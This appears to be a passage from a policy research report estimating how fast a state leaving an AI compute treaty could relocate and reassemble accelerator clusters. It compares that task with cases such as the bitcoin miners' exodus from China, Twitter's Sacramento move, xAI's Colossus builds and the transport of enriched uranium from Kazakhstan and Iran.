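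Kazakhstan had space for the miners but not enough electricity. After repeated power cuts, miners began leaving again in early 2022. One of them, BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines there from China the year before, decided to relocate to North America.

Some machines never left Sichuan. Feng's *Chinese bitcoin miner exodus faces hurdles as equipment remains stuck* quotes a lawyer who thought at least two million were still there at the end of 2021, held up by shipping delays, tariffs and legal disputes. The lawyer's estimate is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times count. If four million machines had shared the 90 EH/s that Chinese miners switched off, according to ForkLog, each would have had on average less than half the capacity of a machine in BIT Mining's first shipment. Either the machines were mostly very old or at least one of the counts is too high.

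### How much of the recovery was new machines?

Many of the mining machines that came online in the second half of 2021 were new, not ones that had shut down earlier, so the six-month recovery is not a useful measure of how long it took to move machines.

In *2021 Year-End Report*, Harper and Vera (2022) put the seven-day average hashrate at 171 EH/s at the end of December, 102 EH/s above the June low. Chinese miners had switched off 71 EH/s according to Cambridge's May figure, or 90 EH/s according to ForkLog. ForkLog also quotes the mining company Bitfury's estimate that about 22 EH/s of this was too outdated to return. That leaves 49 to 68 EH/s of old capacity that could have come back. Even if all of it did, new machines must have supplied the other 34 to 53 EH/s, a third to a half of the recovery.

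But much of the old capacity was still in warehouses or containers at the end of the year. If half of the usable machines were running by then, the share of new machines rises to between two-thirds and three-quarters.

Other evidence also suggests that new machines accounted for a large share of the recovery. Hashrate Index attributed the recovery up to September "primarily" to miners, many of them North American, switching on new machines. George and colleagues found that US imports of mining machines rose 58 percent relative to similar products after the ban, peaking several months later. They think the rise came more from growing American demand than from Chinese owners getting rid of idle equipment.

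Listed mining companies can't account for all of it, though. According to Frumkin, they bought more than 650,000 new machines in 2021, enough for over 65 EH/s, but their total capacity, including old machines, didn't pass 30 EH/s until March 2022. To reach the top of the range, private buyers would have had to install many more. A reasonable guess is that new machines made up a bit more than half. Some of the rest came from machines that never left China and were secretly restarted there.

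### Why miners are an imperfect guide

George and colleagues suggest that AI data centres may be less mobile than mining farms, and differences in the hardware support this. A mining machine needs a power socket, moving air and an ordinary internet connection. It works independently of the machines around it, so it starts earning as soon as somebody plugs it in. Accelerators in a training cluster depend on one another, and thousands of them have to be made to work together. The 2024 installation in Memphis illustrates that job much better than the miners' moves, which understate the work needed after the hardware arrives.

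In other respects the miners had a harder task than a government would. They had to ship their machines across borders and through customs during a pandemic, and most of them had no building ready. A government that gathered its chips at a prepared site inside its own territory would avoid nearly all the delays that held up Bit Digital.

The miners' ordinary seasonal moves are a closer parallel. Before the ban, they moved machines around China to use cheap hydropower. George and colleagues report that Sichuan and Yunnan had 63 percent of the country's mining capacity in the wet summer months and 30 percent in the dry winter. Some of that difference may come from machines that stood idle out of season. Still, it suggests that owners with sites at both ends routinely moved about a third of the world's largest mining fleet between provinces.

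### Twitter leaves Sacramento

Twitter's server racks were much closer to accelerator racks, as cargo, than the bitcoin miners were. Walter Isaacson gives the fullest account of the move in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), which Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day* quotes at length. The Sacramento site cost more than $100 million a year, and Musk wanted to move its machines to another Twitter data centre in Portland, Oregon, roughly a day's drive away.

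At a meeting on 22 December 2022, a manager told Musk that Twitter needed at least six to nine months to leave its Sacramento site safely. The site still had to serve users, and the rooms in Portland needed upgrading because they were built for racks with different sizes and power needs. Musk gave her 90 days. He thought even that was generous, and said movers would need a week to transport the computers and another week to connect them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*. On a flight to Texas soon afterwards, his cousin James suggested that they do it themselves, and Musk had the plane turn round.

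Isaacson describes about 5,200 racks of 30 computers each. Each rack weighed about 2,500 pounds (1.13 tonnes), slightly less than a GB200 rack, and stood 2.4 metres tall, about the same height as one. Business Insider (2023) gives 5,200 as the number of computers, which is unlikely because that many would fill only 173 such racks, far fewer than reportedly moved.

A Twitter employee at the site said that contractors would have to lift the floor panels with suction cups, and that others would then have to disconnect the electric cables and the rods that secured the racks against earthquakes. Musk borrowed a pocket knife from his security guard, pried up a vent and some panels, crawled under the floor, forced open an electrical cabinet and pulled out the plugs.

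Musk's group then rolled the racks out on their own wheels, without crates or padding, and tied them down in a truck with store-bought straps. They had loaded four by three in the afternoon. NTT, the company that ran the building, ordered them to stop. One of its executives warned that some of the floors couldn't take more than 500 pounds and that a 2,000-pound rack would damage them. Musk answered that the rack had four wheels, so each would carry 500 pounds. At Isaacson's figure of 2,500 pounds per rack, each wheel would have carried 625 pounds. Each wheel of a GB200 rack would carry about 750.

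NTT's preferred movers charged $200 an hour, so James found a firm that charged a tenth as much and offered the crew a dollar for every extra rack. He learned too late that the disks contained user data and that staff should have wiped them before the move. The group padlocked the trucks, put Apple tracking tags on the racks and sent the lock combinations to Portland in a spreadsheet. James told Isaacson that "they all made it to Portland safely."

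Futurism, also drawing on the biography, gives the number as more than 700 "servers", evidently meaning racks. They left within days, according to The Asia Business Daily, although many others remained in the building. Musk later dated the shutdown to "around late December, early January", so the remaining racks probably left in January.

If the first 700 racks took between three days and a week, the crews removed 100 to 230 a day. Emptying the whole site at that rate would have taken three to seven weeks. Musk's one-week estimate for transport was too short, but his 90-day deadline allowed plenty of time for the lifting and driving.

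### What broke

Twitter suffered a severe outage a few days after Musk unplugged the first servers, and users saw error messages and blank pages. In April 2023, Musk told the BBC that closing the Sacramento site had been the biggest crisis of his time at the company. He called it "quite catastrophic" (Fortune, 2023). Much of the software would only work with the Sacramento data centre, although he had thought the data centres were interchangeable. "We lost a lot of functionality, and we really rushed to put it back," he said.

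Musk told Isaacson in March 2023 that the code had contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento, places where programmers had specified that data center instead of letting the software find an available one. Some things were still broken, and Musk admitted that "the whole Sacramento shutdown was a mistake". The Asia Business Daily describes about two months of instability. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Musk, also blames the move for later failures, including the trouble with Ron DeSantis's campaign launch on Twitter. That link is harder to establish, because Twitter had lost thousands of employees in the meantime and had other outages with other causes.

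### Planned time and actual time

The managers and Musk were estimating different jobs. The managers wanted to leave Sacramento without interrupting a service that hundreds of millions of people used, and their six to nine months included preparing the rooms in Portland. Musk skipped most of that work, which left unplugging heavy cabinets and driving them north. A government that had decided to break a treaty could skip much of it too, so data-centre operators' estimates for a normal relocation are not a reliable minimum for reassembly time.

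Seven hundred GB300 racks would hold 50,400 accelerators, so the pace in Sacramento would be alarming if a crew could match it with AI hardware. But AI hardware would probably take longer to move. Twitter's computers were older and air-cooled, so nobody had to drain coolant. They were also worth far less than accelerators, so rough handling put less money at risk. And Twitter's racks all stood in one building, whereas a crew would have to collect dispersed chips from many buildings.

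James's remark about the safe arrival is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that the trucks reached Portland with their cargo, not how many computers started when plugged in or how many failed in the following weeks. Each rack held 30 separate computers, so Twitter could have lost quite a few without much effect on the others. In a 72-accelerator rack, a loose connection can interrupt a training run that depends on all the accelerators.

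Twitter's worst problem, on the other hand, would matter less to a government starting a new training run, because the receiving site would have no existing service to keep running. It would still matter where the chips came from. If an agreement still allowed people to use existing AI models, hospitals, companies and government offices might depend on those chips every day, and some of their software would stop working when the chips were removed.

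## Installing 100,000 accelerators in Memphis in 2024

Twitter's departure from Sacramento shows how quickly people can remove racks from a building, but installing racks and making them work together takes longer. In the best-known case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, turned a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a training cluster called Colossus in 2024, with 100,000 H100s. Most accounts say this took either 122 days or 19 days, but the two figures measure very different things.

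### The 122 days and the 19 days

The longer figure comes from Musk, who posted on 2 September 2024 that his team had brought the cluster online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). That puts the start in early May, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also dates the groundbreaking to that month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April, 131 days before Musk's post (*Colossus 1*). The 122 days therefore cover the whole job of converting the factory, bringing in power and cooling, laying the network and installing the machines.

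The shorter figure comes from a press release in which NVIDIA (2024) said that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. NVIDIA gave no dates and didn't say how many accelerators that first training used. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports a looser version from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in which xAI set up the entire 100,000-GPU machine in 19 days. That would mean about 5,300 accelerators a day, far more than any of the dated counts suggest.

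The 19 days probably ended around 22 July 2024, when Musk announced that the cluster had gone live. The first rack would then have arrived around 3 July. Data Center Dynamics (2024) doubted that training had started by 22 July, because debugging takes time, and cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI had only about 32,000 accelerators. NVIDIA may have counted a small test run as the start of training.

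| Date | Accelerators | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | about 32,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate in Data Center Dynamics |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | Musk and Epoch AI |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| 22 July 2025 | 230,000 | Epoch AI |

The first two estimates can't both be right if they count the same thing. SemiAnalysis may have counted machines in the building, and Epoch AI only those that had power.

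### Building, power and cooling

xAI says people told it to expect 24 months. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors, also gives about two years as the usual time for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The factory saved much of that time, since it already had walls, a roof and a substation next door. Even so, crews worked there for about 60 days before the first rack arrived, if it came on 3 July. A government with a prepared hall could skip this half of the project.

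Power was harder to get than the building. SpaceX puts the cluster's demand at about 130 megawatts, while Tom's Hardware quotes an estimate of 155. In July 2024 the site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for 5,000 or 6,000 accelerators. MLGW, the Memphis utility, said it planned to raise that to 50 megawatts by adding circuit breakers to the old Electrolux substation. The local broadcaster WREG reported that the work would cost $760,000 and was due by 1 August.

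The next 100 megawatts required a new substation and the consent of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies electricity to the region's utilities. The TVA's board agreed in November 2024 (Smart Energy International, *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power*, 2024), two months after Musk had declared the cluster complete. Fortune (2025) reported that MLGW was still working on the connection in January 2025. By May, about a year after construction began, MLGW could supply the full 150 megawatts (MLGW, 2025).

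xAI didn't wait for the grid. It brought in mobile gas turbines, and on 26 August 2024 a Memphis coalition (2024) complained to the county health department that nearly 20 of them, with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts, stood on the site, apparently without any application for air permits. Together with 50 megawatts from the grid, that makes 150. Musk's claim of 100,000 working accelerators is therefore plausible, but there was little power to spare. If the substation upgrade had run late, or a few turbines had been out of service, xAI could not have run them all at full load. By March 2025 aerial images showed 35 turbines, according to the civil rights organisation NAACP, which threatened to sue over the pollution.

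Inspectors can't assume that a hall with a weak grid connection is unusable, because turbines could power it. Air permit rules would be very unlikely to stop a government from running turbines if it had already decided to break a treaty.

xAI also needed batteries. Accelerators in a training run compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power demand jumps up and down within milliseconds. The technology journalist Patrick Kennedy toured the site during and after construction. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, explains that these jumps strained the power system until the team put Tesla battery units in between to absorb them.

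Cooling followed the same pattern, with quick-to-install equipment first and permanent equipment later. Large pipes carry water from the racks to outdoor cooling machines, which were air-cooled chillers at first. xAI later added cooling towers, and Epoch AI found that xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers by February 2026.

### Racks and cables

Each Colossus rack holds eight servers with eight accelerators each, plus a cooling distribution unit. Crews arranged the racks in groups of eight, with 512 accelerators per group, and filled four halls with about 25,000 accelerators each. The whole cluster needed about 1,560 racks.

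The network took a great deal of manual work. Each server has nine fast links, one for each of its eight accelerators and one for its ordinary processors, so 12,500 servers need 112,500 links to the first layer of switches. NVIDIA describes a network with three layers. If xAI gave every layer the same capacity as the one below, it needed roughly another 200,000 links between switches. Crews had to cut the fibre to length, fit the connectors and label each run. If the servers were moved to a site with a finished network, crews would only have to plug them in, but at the Memphis pace that would still mean more than 1,800 connections a day.

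Most of this work went on at the same time. Kennedy met some of the people laying the cables when he visited in August, and during construction he also saw crews moving huge power cables into place and racks coming online. Dividing the cluster into halls helped because engineers could test or use one hall while electricians and cable crews worked in the next.

If the first rack arrived on 3 July and the last accelerators came online by 2 September, xAI installed 100,000 accelerators in 61 days, or about 1,600 accelerators (26 racks) a day. The SemiAnalysis estimate implies a nearly steady pace of 1,700 a day up to 22 July and 1,600 a day afterwards. If the first rack arrived in mid-July instead, the average would be about 2,000 a day.

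Epoch AI's dates imply a much faster finish, with 75,000 accelerators starting up in the 22 days after 11 August, or about 3,400 a day. Some of them had probably already been installed and were waiting for power, so this rate is better evidence of how fast xAI could switch accelerators on than of how fast it could install them.

Musk's movers removed 100 to 230 racks a day from Sacramento, about four to nine times as many as xAI installed daily in Memphis. A crew emptying many small sites would be slower than the Sacramento movers, but installation would probably still be the slowest stage of reassembly unless the government had too few people to dismantle the old sites.

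### Commissioning

Engineers commission a cluster by testing single machines first and then larger and larger groups. They fill the coolant loops and check for leaks, install the same version of the firmware (basic control software) on every server, and then do a burn-in, running each server at full load for hours or days. Electronics fail most often when they are new, because a weak chip or a poor solder joint tends to fail the first few times it gets hot. Burn-in helps engineers find these parts before a training run depends on them.

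The engineers then measure how fast data moves between servers. A dirty or badly seated fibre connector may still carry data, but more slowly or with errors that force the server to resend it. One slow link can delay thousands of accelerators, and engineers may not notice it until a large job is running, so the last test is usually a trial training run.

Engineers at Colossus dealt with mismatched firmware, cable faults and occasional errors from cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a chip. These problems needed frequent debugging, according to *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025). Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers, and having two manufacturers may explain some of the mismatches.

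Each of the 12,500 servers needs at least one coolant inlet and one outlet, so Colossus has at least 25,000 couplings that could leak. If one in a thousand did, technicians would have at least 25 leaks to find and repair. A technician can open the Supermicro servers' couplings with one hand, so replacing a bad one needn't take long.

A cluster of this size almost never has all its hardware working. If each accelerator, together with its cables and its share of the server, failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 26 minutes on average. Operators therefore save the state of a training run frequently, and after a failure restart from the last saved copy without the broken server.

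Operators can leave servers out because large training runs usually divide the accelerators into many groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. If one group is missing, the others continue and the run takes slightly longer. If each of Colossus's 195 groups of 512 accelerators held one copy, losing ten would slow training by about 5 percent.

A government in a hurry could start a forbidden run before all its accelerators work. Suppose that 90 percent of them work, that the rest need ten more days of repairs, and that the run would take 23 days on the full cluster. Starting at once would take about 26 days, even without the broken machines, while waiting for the repairs would take 33. Other states should therefore expect the run to start well before the whole cluster is working.

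### Colossus 2 and Abilene

xAI went on to double Colossus to 200,000 accelerators, which it says took 92 days. But its own timeline has the larger cluster complete 276 days after groundbreaking, and 122 plus 92 makes only 214. The 92 days must leave out about two months somewhere, perhaps a gap between the two phases.

The same problem affects the figures for Colossus 2, xAI's next site in the Memphis area. SpaceX says the first 110,000 GB200 accelerators came online in 91 days and another 110,000, of the GB300 type, in 64 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing beside an existing building to 28 February 2025. It lists the first cluster as running by 19 October, 233 days later, and the second by 6 April 2026, after another 169 days. Satellite images are taken only occasionally, so either cluster may have started some weeks before the date of the image, but that can't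 explain the whole difference. SpaceX evidently began its first count long after work on the site had started.

The data center in Abilene, Texas, is a useful comparison because other companies built it. The cloud company Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, a year after land clearing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first of eight buildings was fully working by 26 September, with about 50,000 accelerators. That is 430 to 570 accelerators a day, depending on when in June deliveries began. Epoch AI inferred the September date partly by judging that three months was long enough to get the building working, so the rate is not an independent measurement.

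Racks delivered to Abilene sometimes didn't go into use immediately. Oracle told investors on a December 2025 call that the site had received more than 96,000 GB200s, according to Converge Digest. Epoch AI doesn't count the second building as fully operational until 24 December, so many of those accelerators were probably still being installed or tested.

The pace then rose. Oracle had delivered 42 percent of Abilene's capacity to its customer in June 2026 and 75 percent by 10 September (Oracle 2026). If every building holds as many accelerators as the first, Oracle delivered about 130,000 accelerators in three months, or 1,400 a day.

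| Build | Accelerators | Days | Accelerators per day | Racks per day | H100-equivalents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first phase | 100,000 | 61 | 1,600 | 26 | 1,600 |
| Colossus, doubling | 100,000 | 92 | 1,100 | 17 | 1,100 |
| Abilene, first building | about 50,000 | 88–117 | 430–570 | 6–8 | 1,100–1,400 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 | 91 | 1,200 | 17 | 3,000 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 | 64 | 1,700 | 24 | 4,300 |
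| Abilene, June to September 2026 | about 130,000 | about 92 | 1,400 | 20 | 3,600 |

The periods in the table are not quite comparable. The first figures for Colossus and Abilene start when the first racks arrived, while the builders' counts for the others may include some work on power and cooling. The racks-per-day figures assume 64 accelerators in each Colossus rack and 72 in each of the others.

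The fastest installation at a single site may be more recent. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 gained at least 220,000 accelerators between 6 April and 15 June 2026, or about 3,100 a day. But Epoch based the estimate on SpaceX's plans and the site's power and cooling capacity, so some accelerators may have come online earlier or later. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs in a little over three months, which is a similar rate but across all its sites.

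### The effect of factory assembly

Although the newer racks arrive with all 72 accelerators already connected, xAI didn't install noticeably more racks or accelerators a day at Colossus 2 than it had in 2024. One reason may be that xAI had already avoided much of the on-site assembly in 2024, because the older machines also seem to have arrived as racks. NVIDIA described the first rack rolling onto the floor.

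Installing nearly the same number of racks a day adds 2.7 times as much computing capacity with GB300 racks, because each counts as 180 H100-equivalents and an older Colossus rack counts as 64. The same capacity also needs less cabling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 100,000 accelerator links to the first layer of switches, but 556 GB300 racks match its capacity with 72 links each, about 40,000 in all.

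Oracle (2026) offers more direct evidence that the work itself has become faster. In March 2026 the company said that the time from delivering a rack to earning revenue from it had fallen by 60 percent in several months, and that its crews now worked on several phases of delivery in parallel. It did not give the time in days. Some of the improvement probably came from solving the early problems of a new product, and a crew new to these racks would have to learn some of the same lessons.

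### Used machines and smaller crews

Nearly all of these figures come from companies with something to sell. NVIDIA was advertising its network equipment, SpaceX was selling shares, and Supermicro paid for Kennedy's tour, which also needed Musk's approval. But satellite images and the complaint about the turbines give some outside support for the dates of the first Colossus build, so 1,600 accelerators a day is a fair figure for what xAI achieved. Companies are more likely to publicise a build that went well, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast an average operator would install accelerators.

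xAI had new machines and plenty of help from the companies that made them. Kennedy attributes the speed to "a surge of experts", and says he would have had a different idea of how many people were involved if he had seen only the finished site. A government leaving a treaty might lose access to NVIDIA's engineers and spare parts, and it would need some of its own specialists at the sites it was emptying. Movers are easy to hire, but far fewer people can trace an intermittent network fault among thousands of servers. With power and network ready, the crew would usually set the pace, so half as many qualified people would install roughly half as many machines a day.

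One advantage of used machines is that most of their early failures have already happened. Musk has said that GPUs are reliable once they are past the initial debugging, according to Video Highlight's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, a summary of an interview. But moving the machines can loosen parts that were working, and technicians would have to inspect and clean the fibre connectors before plugging them in again. Chips from many small sites would also be different models with different firmware, making them harder to manage than Colossus's new servers, which came from two suppliers.

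We can only guess how much all this would slow the work. If it reduced xAI's rate by a quarter to a half, a strong crew would install 800 to 1,200 used accelerators a day. For a prepared site, about 1,000 a day is a reasonable middle estimate, and 500 is a cautious low one, close to the early pace at Abilene. A government that could gather a crew as large as xAI's might manage 2,000, because it wouldn't have to wait for turbines and substations as xAI did.

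## Moving fissile material: Kazakhstan in 1994 and Iran since 2015

A cluster of GB300 racks as powerful as the first phase of Colossus would weigh more than 800 tonnes. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons, weighs less than half a tonne, and a single truck could carry it. But uranium isn't always quick to move. In 1994 an American team spent six weeks removing about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Kazakhstan, most of it on packing.

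### How much uranium a bomb takes

A "significant quantity" is the amount of material the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon, including losses in processing. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. For low-enriched uranium (LEU), it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further and would leave some uranium-235 in the waste.

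These figures cover only the uranium-235, so the total weight of a shipment depends on its enrichment. A significant quantity is about 1.9 tonnes of uranium at 4 percent enrichment but only 42 kilograms at 60 percent, which cuts the weight to be moved per weapon by a factor of 45. By comparison, the computing capacity of AI hardware per tonne rose less than sixfold from the H100 server to the Vera Rubin rack.

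The IAEA also estimates "conversion times", or how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table gives the weight of the uranium or plutonium alone, except for spent fuel, where it gives the weight of the whole load, about 1 percent of which is plutonium.

| Material | Weight of one significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
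| HEU metal, 90 percent enriched | 28 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure HEU compounds, 60 percent enriched | 42 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | roughly 1 tonne of fuel | 1–3 months |
| LEU, 4 percent enriched | about 1.9 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state already has all the plants it needs, has practised with harmless substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. This is like assuming that a data hall already has power, cooling and a network. The times exclude transporting the material to the plant and assembling the weapon.

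Some critics consider these amounts too high. One of them, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and HEU to about an eighth, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. By these figures, one weapon would take about 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235, and a car could carry enough for several weapons.

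### Why a light cargo can be hard to pack

People who pack HEU have to prevent an accidental chain reaction. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium metal can sustain one at about 50 kilograms. In a water solution, less than a kilogram of uranium-235 can be enough, because water slows the neutrons and slow neutrons are more likely to split another nucleus. Such an accident could kill anyone standing nearby with a burst of radiation, though it wouldn't explode like a bomb.

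Packers therefore put a small amount of dry material in each container and use containers bulky enough to keep the batches apart. They also have to consider the whole load, because two batches that are safe on their own can be dangerous side by side.

Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, is also a chemical hazard. It reacts with moisture in the air and releases hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that burns skin and lungs. Fine shavings of uranium metal can catch fire. Fresh HEU, however, gives off so little radiation that workers can handle it without heavy shielding, whereas spent reactor fuel has to travel in casks that weigh many tonnes.

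### Project Sapphire

The uranium in Kazakhstan was left over from a Soviet project to develop naval reactors, according to Air Force Magazine (1995). After the Soviet Union broke up, it remained at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk. Kazakhstan didn't want to keep it, and the United States agreed to take it away in a secret operation called Project Sapphire.

That decision took a long time. Janet Bogue, an American diplomat, recalled in an interview for ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that officials in Washington at first didn't believe the material was highly enriched, so her team had to arrange for samples to be sent to the United States. She said the whole project took "well over a year".

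The planners were more accurate about the work on site. Alex Riedy, who worked at the Y-12 nuclear plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, led a group that estimated the job would take 31 people six weeks, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. The United States sent 31 people, who were away for 45 days, including the flights.

DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a once-secret account that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency has declassified, gives most of the dates:

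| Dates in 1994 | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 October | Flights to Kazakhstan | 3 |
| 11–13 October | Setting up equipment | 3 |
| 14 October–11 November | Packing the uranium | 29 |
| 12–15 November | Rest, then packing up equipment | 4 |
| 16–19 November | Waiting for aircraft | 4 |
| 20–21 November | Flights to the United States | 2 |

Twenty-five of the 31 were technicians. The others were a doctor, a communications specialist, three interpreters and a naval officer who dealt with the embassy. The material weighed about 2,200 kilograms, contained about 600 kilograms of uranium-235 and filled 1,032 containers of many shapes and sizes. It included lumps of metal, pellets of uranium oxide, fuel rods made of uranium and beryllium (a metal whose dust damages the lungs), shavings, contaminated graphite and production waste.

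The technicians emptied the old containers, measured how much uranium each batch held, and baked some batches to drive off moisture. They then packed the material into 1,400 steel cans of about a litre each and put the cans into 55-gallon drums, according to Time's *Arms Control*. They filled 448 drums and bolted them together in groups of eight for the flight.

Each drum held about three cans, with 4.9 kilograms of material, including only 1.3 kilograms of uranium-235. As pure metal, 600 kilograms of uranium would fill about 32 litres, less than a sixth of one drum. The material was too light to need so many drums. They were probably used because the uranium had to be kept dry and spread out, and because the scrap was varied.

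The team packed for 12 hours a day, six days a week. Over about 25 working days, 25 technicians averaged 18 drums a day, which together held about 24 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly one significant quantity. They used up gloves, tape, plastic bags and respirator filters so fast that they needed two large crates of extra supplies. A plant employee took two team members into a building where uranium and beryllium were burning in a container. Luckily, both had respirators and protective clothing.

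Bad weather, mechanical trouble and confusion over orders then delayed the departure. Military planners had asked for five C-5s, the largest American transport aircraft, but only three reached the staging base in Turkey, and the duty officers didn't know about the request for the other two. One C-5 left Kazakhstan with half of the uranium on 20 November, and the other half left the next day. The aircraft flew non-stop to Dover, Delaware, refuelling in the air three times. Accounts differ on whether two or three aircraft made the trip.

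In Delaware, crews loaded the drums onto government trucks, drove them to Y-12 and stored them there, according to Andrews's memo for the US nuclear safety board, *Staff Observations of Department of Energy (DOE) and Lockheed Martin Energy Systems'*. The drive is roughly 1,000 kilometres and takes a long day.

Packing took about ten times as long as travelling halfway round the world, and the team waited for aircraft longer than it flew. Even so, this was fast by industry standards. Hazel O'Leary, then US Energy Secretary, said the team had done six months of work in six weeks.

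A government breaking a treaty might not need even that long. Project Sapphire had to meet American and international shipping rules, and it started with scrap in a thousand unsuitable containers. Its planners, like Twitter's managers in Sacramento, were estimating how long a careful job would take. A state that keeps its HEU in one chemical form, in containers built for transport, could skip nearly all the packing.

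Accounts of the total differ slightly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of HEU, while DTRA gives about 600 kilograms of uranium-235 alone. At 90 percent enrichment, these figures amount to between 21 and 24 significant quantities.

### Iran's shipment to Russia in 2015

The nuclear deal of July 2015 required Iran to give up nearly all of its enriched uranium. On 28 December, a Russian ship left Iran with more than 25,000 pounds (11.3 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium. A State Department spokesman said the cargo included uranium enriched to 5 and 20 percent, scrap metal and unfinished reactor fuel plates (Space Daily, *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal*).

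The shipment took five months to arrange. Iran had to decide whether to export its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, dilute it or make it into fuel plates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia removes Iran's enriched uranium as per nuke deal* reports that the ship carried whatever Iran had not yet turned into plates. In exchange, Iran received natural uranium, some of it from Kazakhstan (Sanger and Kramer, 2015, *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia*). Diplomats spent part of the five months on these arrangements, so the physical work must have taken less time.

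WGBH's *Iran Ships Over 25K Pounds Of Uranium To Russia* (2015) quotes John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, as saying that the shipment "more than triples our previous 2-3 month breakout timeline". The shipment therefore raised the breakout time to at least six to nine months. Iran's other commitments under the deal, including the limits on its centrifuges, brought it to a year.

Removing one shipload of LEU could have such a large effect because Iran would have had to start again from natural uranium and repeat the early stages of enrichment, which take most of the effort. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of LEU, less than a fifth of a significant quantity. If the exported cargo averaged 4 percent enrichment, it contained at most 450 kilograms of uranium-235, or six significant quantities.

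The effect didn't last, because Iran still had centrifuges and began rebuilding its stock after the deal broke down. By June 2025 it had 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium, nearly as much as it had shipped out, and some of it was far more highly enriched.

### Iran's 60 percent uranium since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that on the first day of the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had checked all but 8 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent and more than eight tonnes at 5 percent or less.

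At 60 percent, uranium has only two unwanted atoms for every three atoms of uranium-235, so it needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This fits the Associated Press (2025) report that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. If the NRDC is right about the amount needed per weapon, it would be enough for about 85.

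The stock is uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature. It weighs about 650 kilograms including the fluorine, half as much as one GB200 rack.

Iran seems to have moved much of it with very little effort. Satellite images from before the attacks show a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan, a nuclear site in central Iran. The IAEA believes the containers held highly enriched uranium, according to remarks by its head, Rafael Grossi, reported in Particle News' *IAEA Says Most of Iran's 60% Enriched Uranium Likely Stored in Isfahan* (2026). About 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium is thought to be in the tunnels. If all of that was on the truck, each container held about 11 kilograms of uranium, and the truck carried nearly five significant quantities.

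Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 47 trucks in GB300 racks, or 16 in Vera Rubin racks. Analysts could hardly miss a convoy like that arriving at one building in satellite images, but they could easily overlook one truck carrying 18 containers, or fail to recognise what was in them.

The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all from Iran. In July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. Inspectors returned to sites that the attacks had not hit, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones.

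The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of HEU within a month. Its check of Iran's HEU was overdue by the end of July 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By November 2026, nearly a year and a half had passed since the last check.

In the same report, from February 2026, the IAEA disclosed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the Isfahan tunnels. It had never before reported where Iran kept such uranium, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). Its analysts had also seen images of vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance, but couldn't tell what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

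The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In its June report, the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock. Grossi still thought most of the HEU was at Isfahan, but he based this estimate on what inspectors knew before the war and on satellite images.

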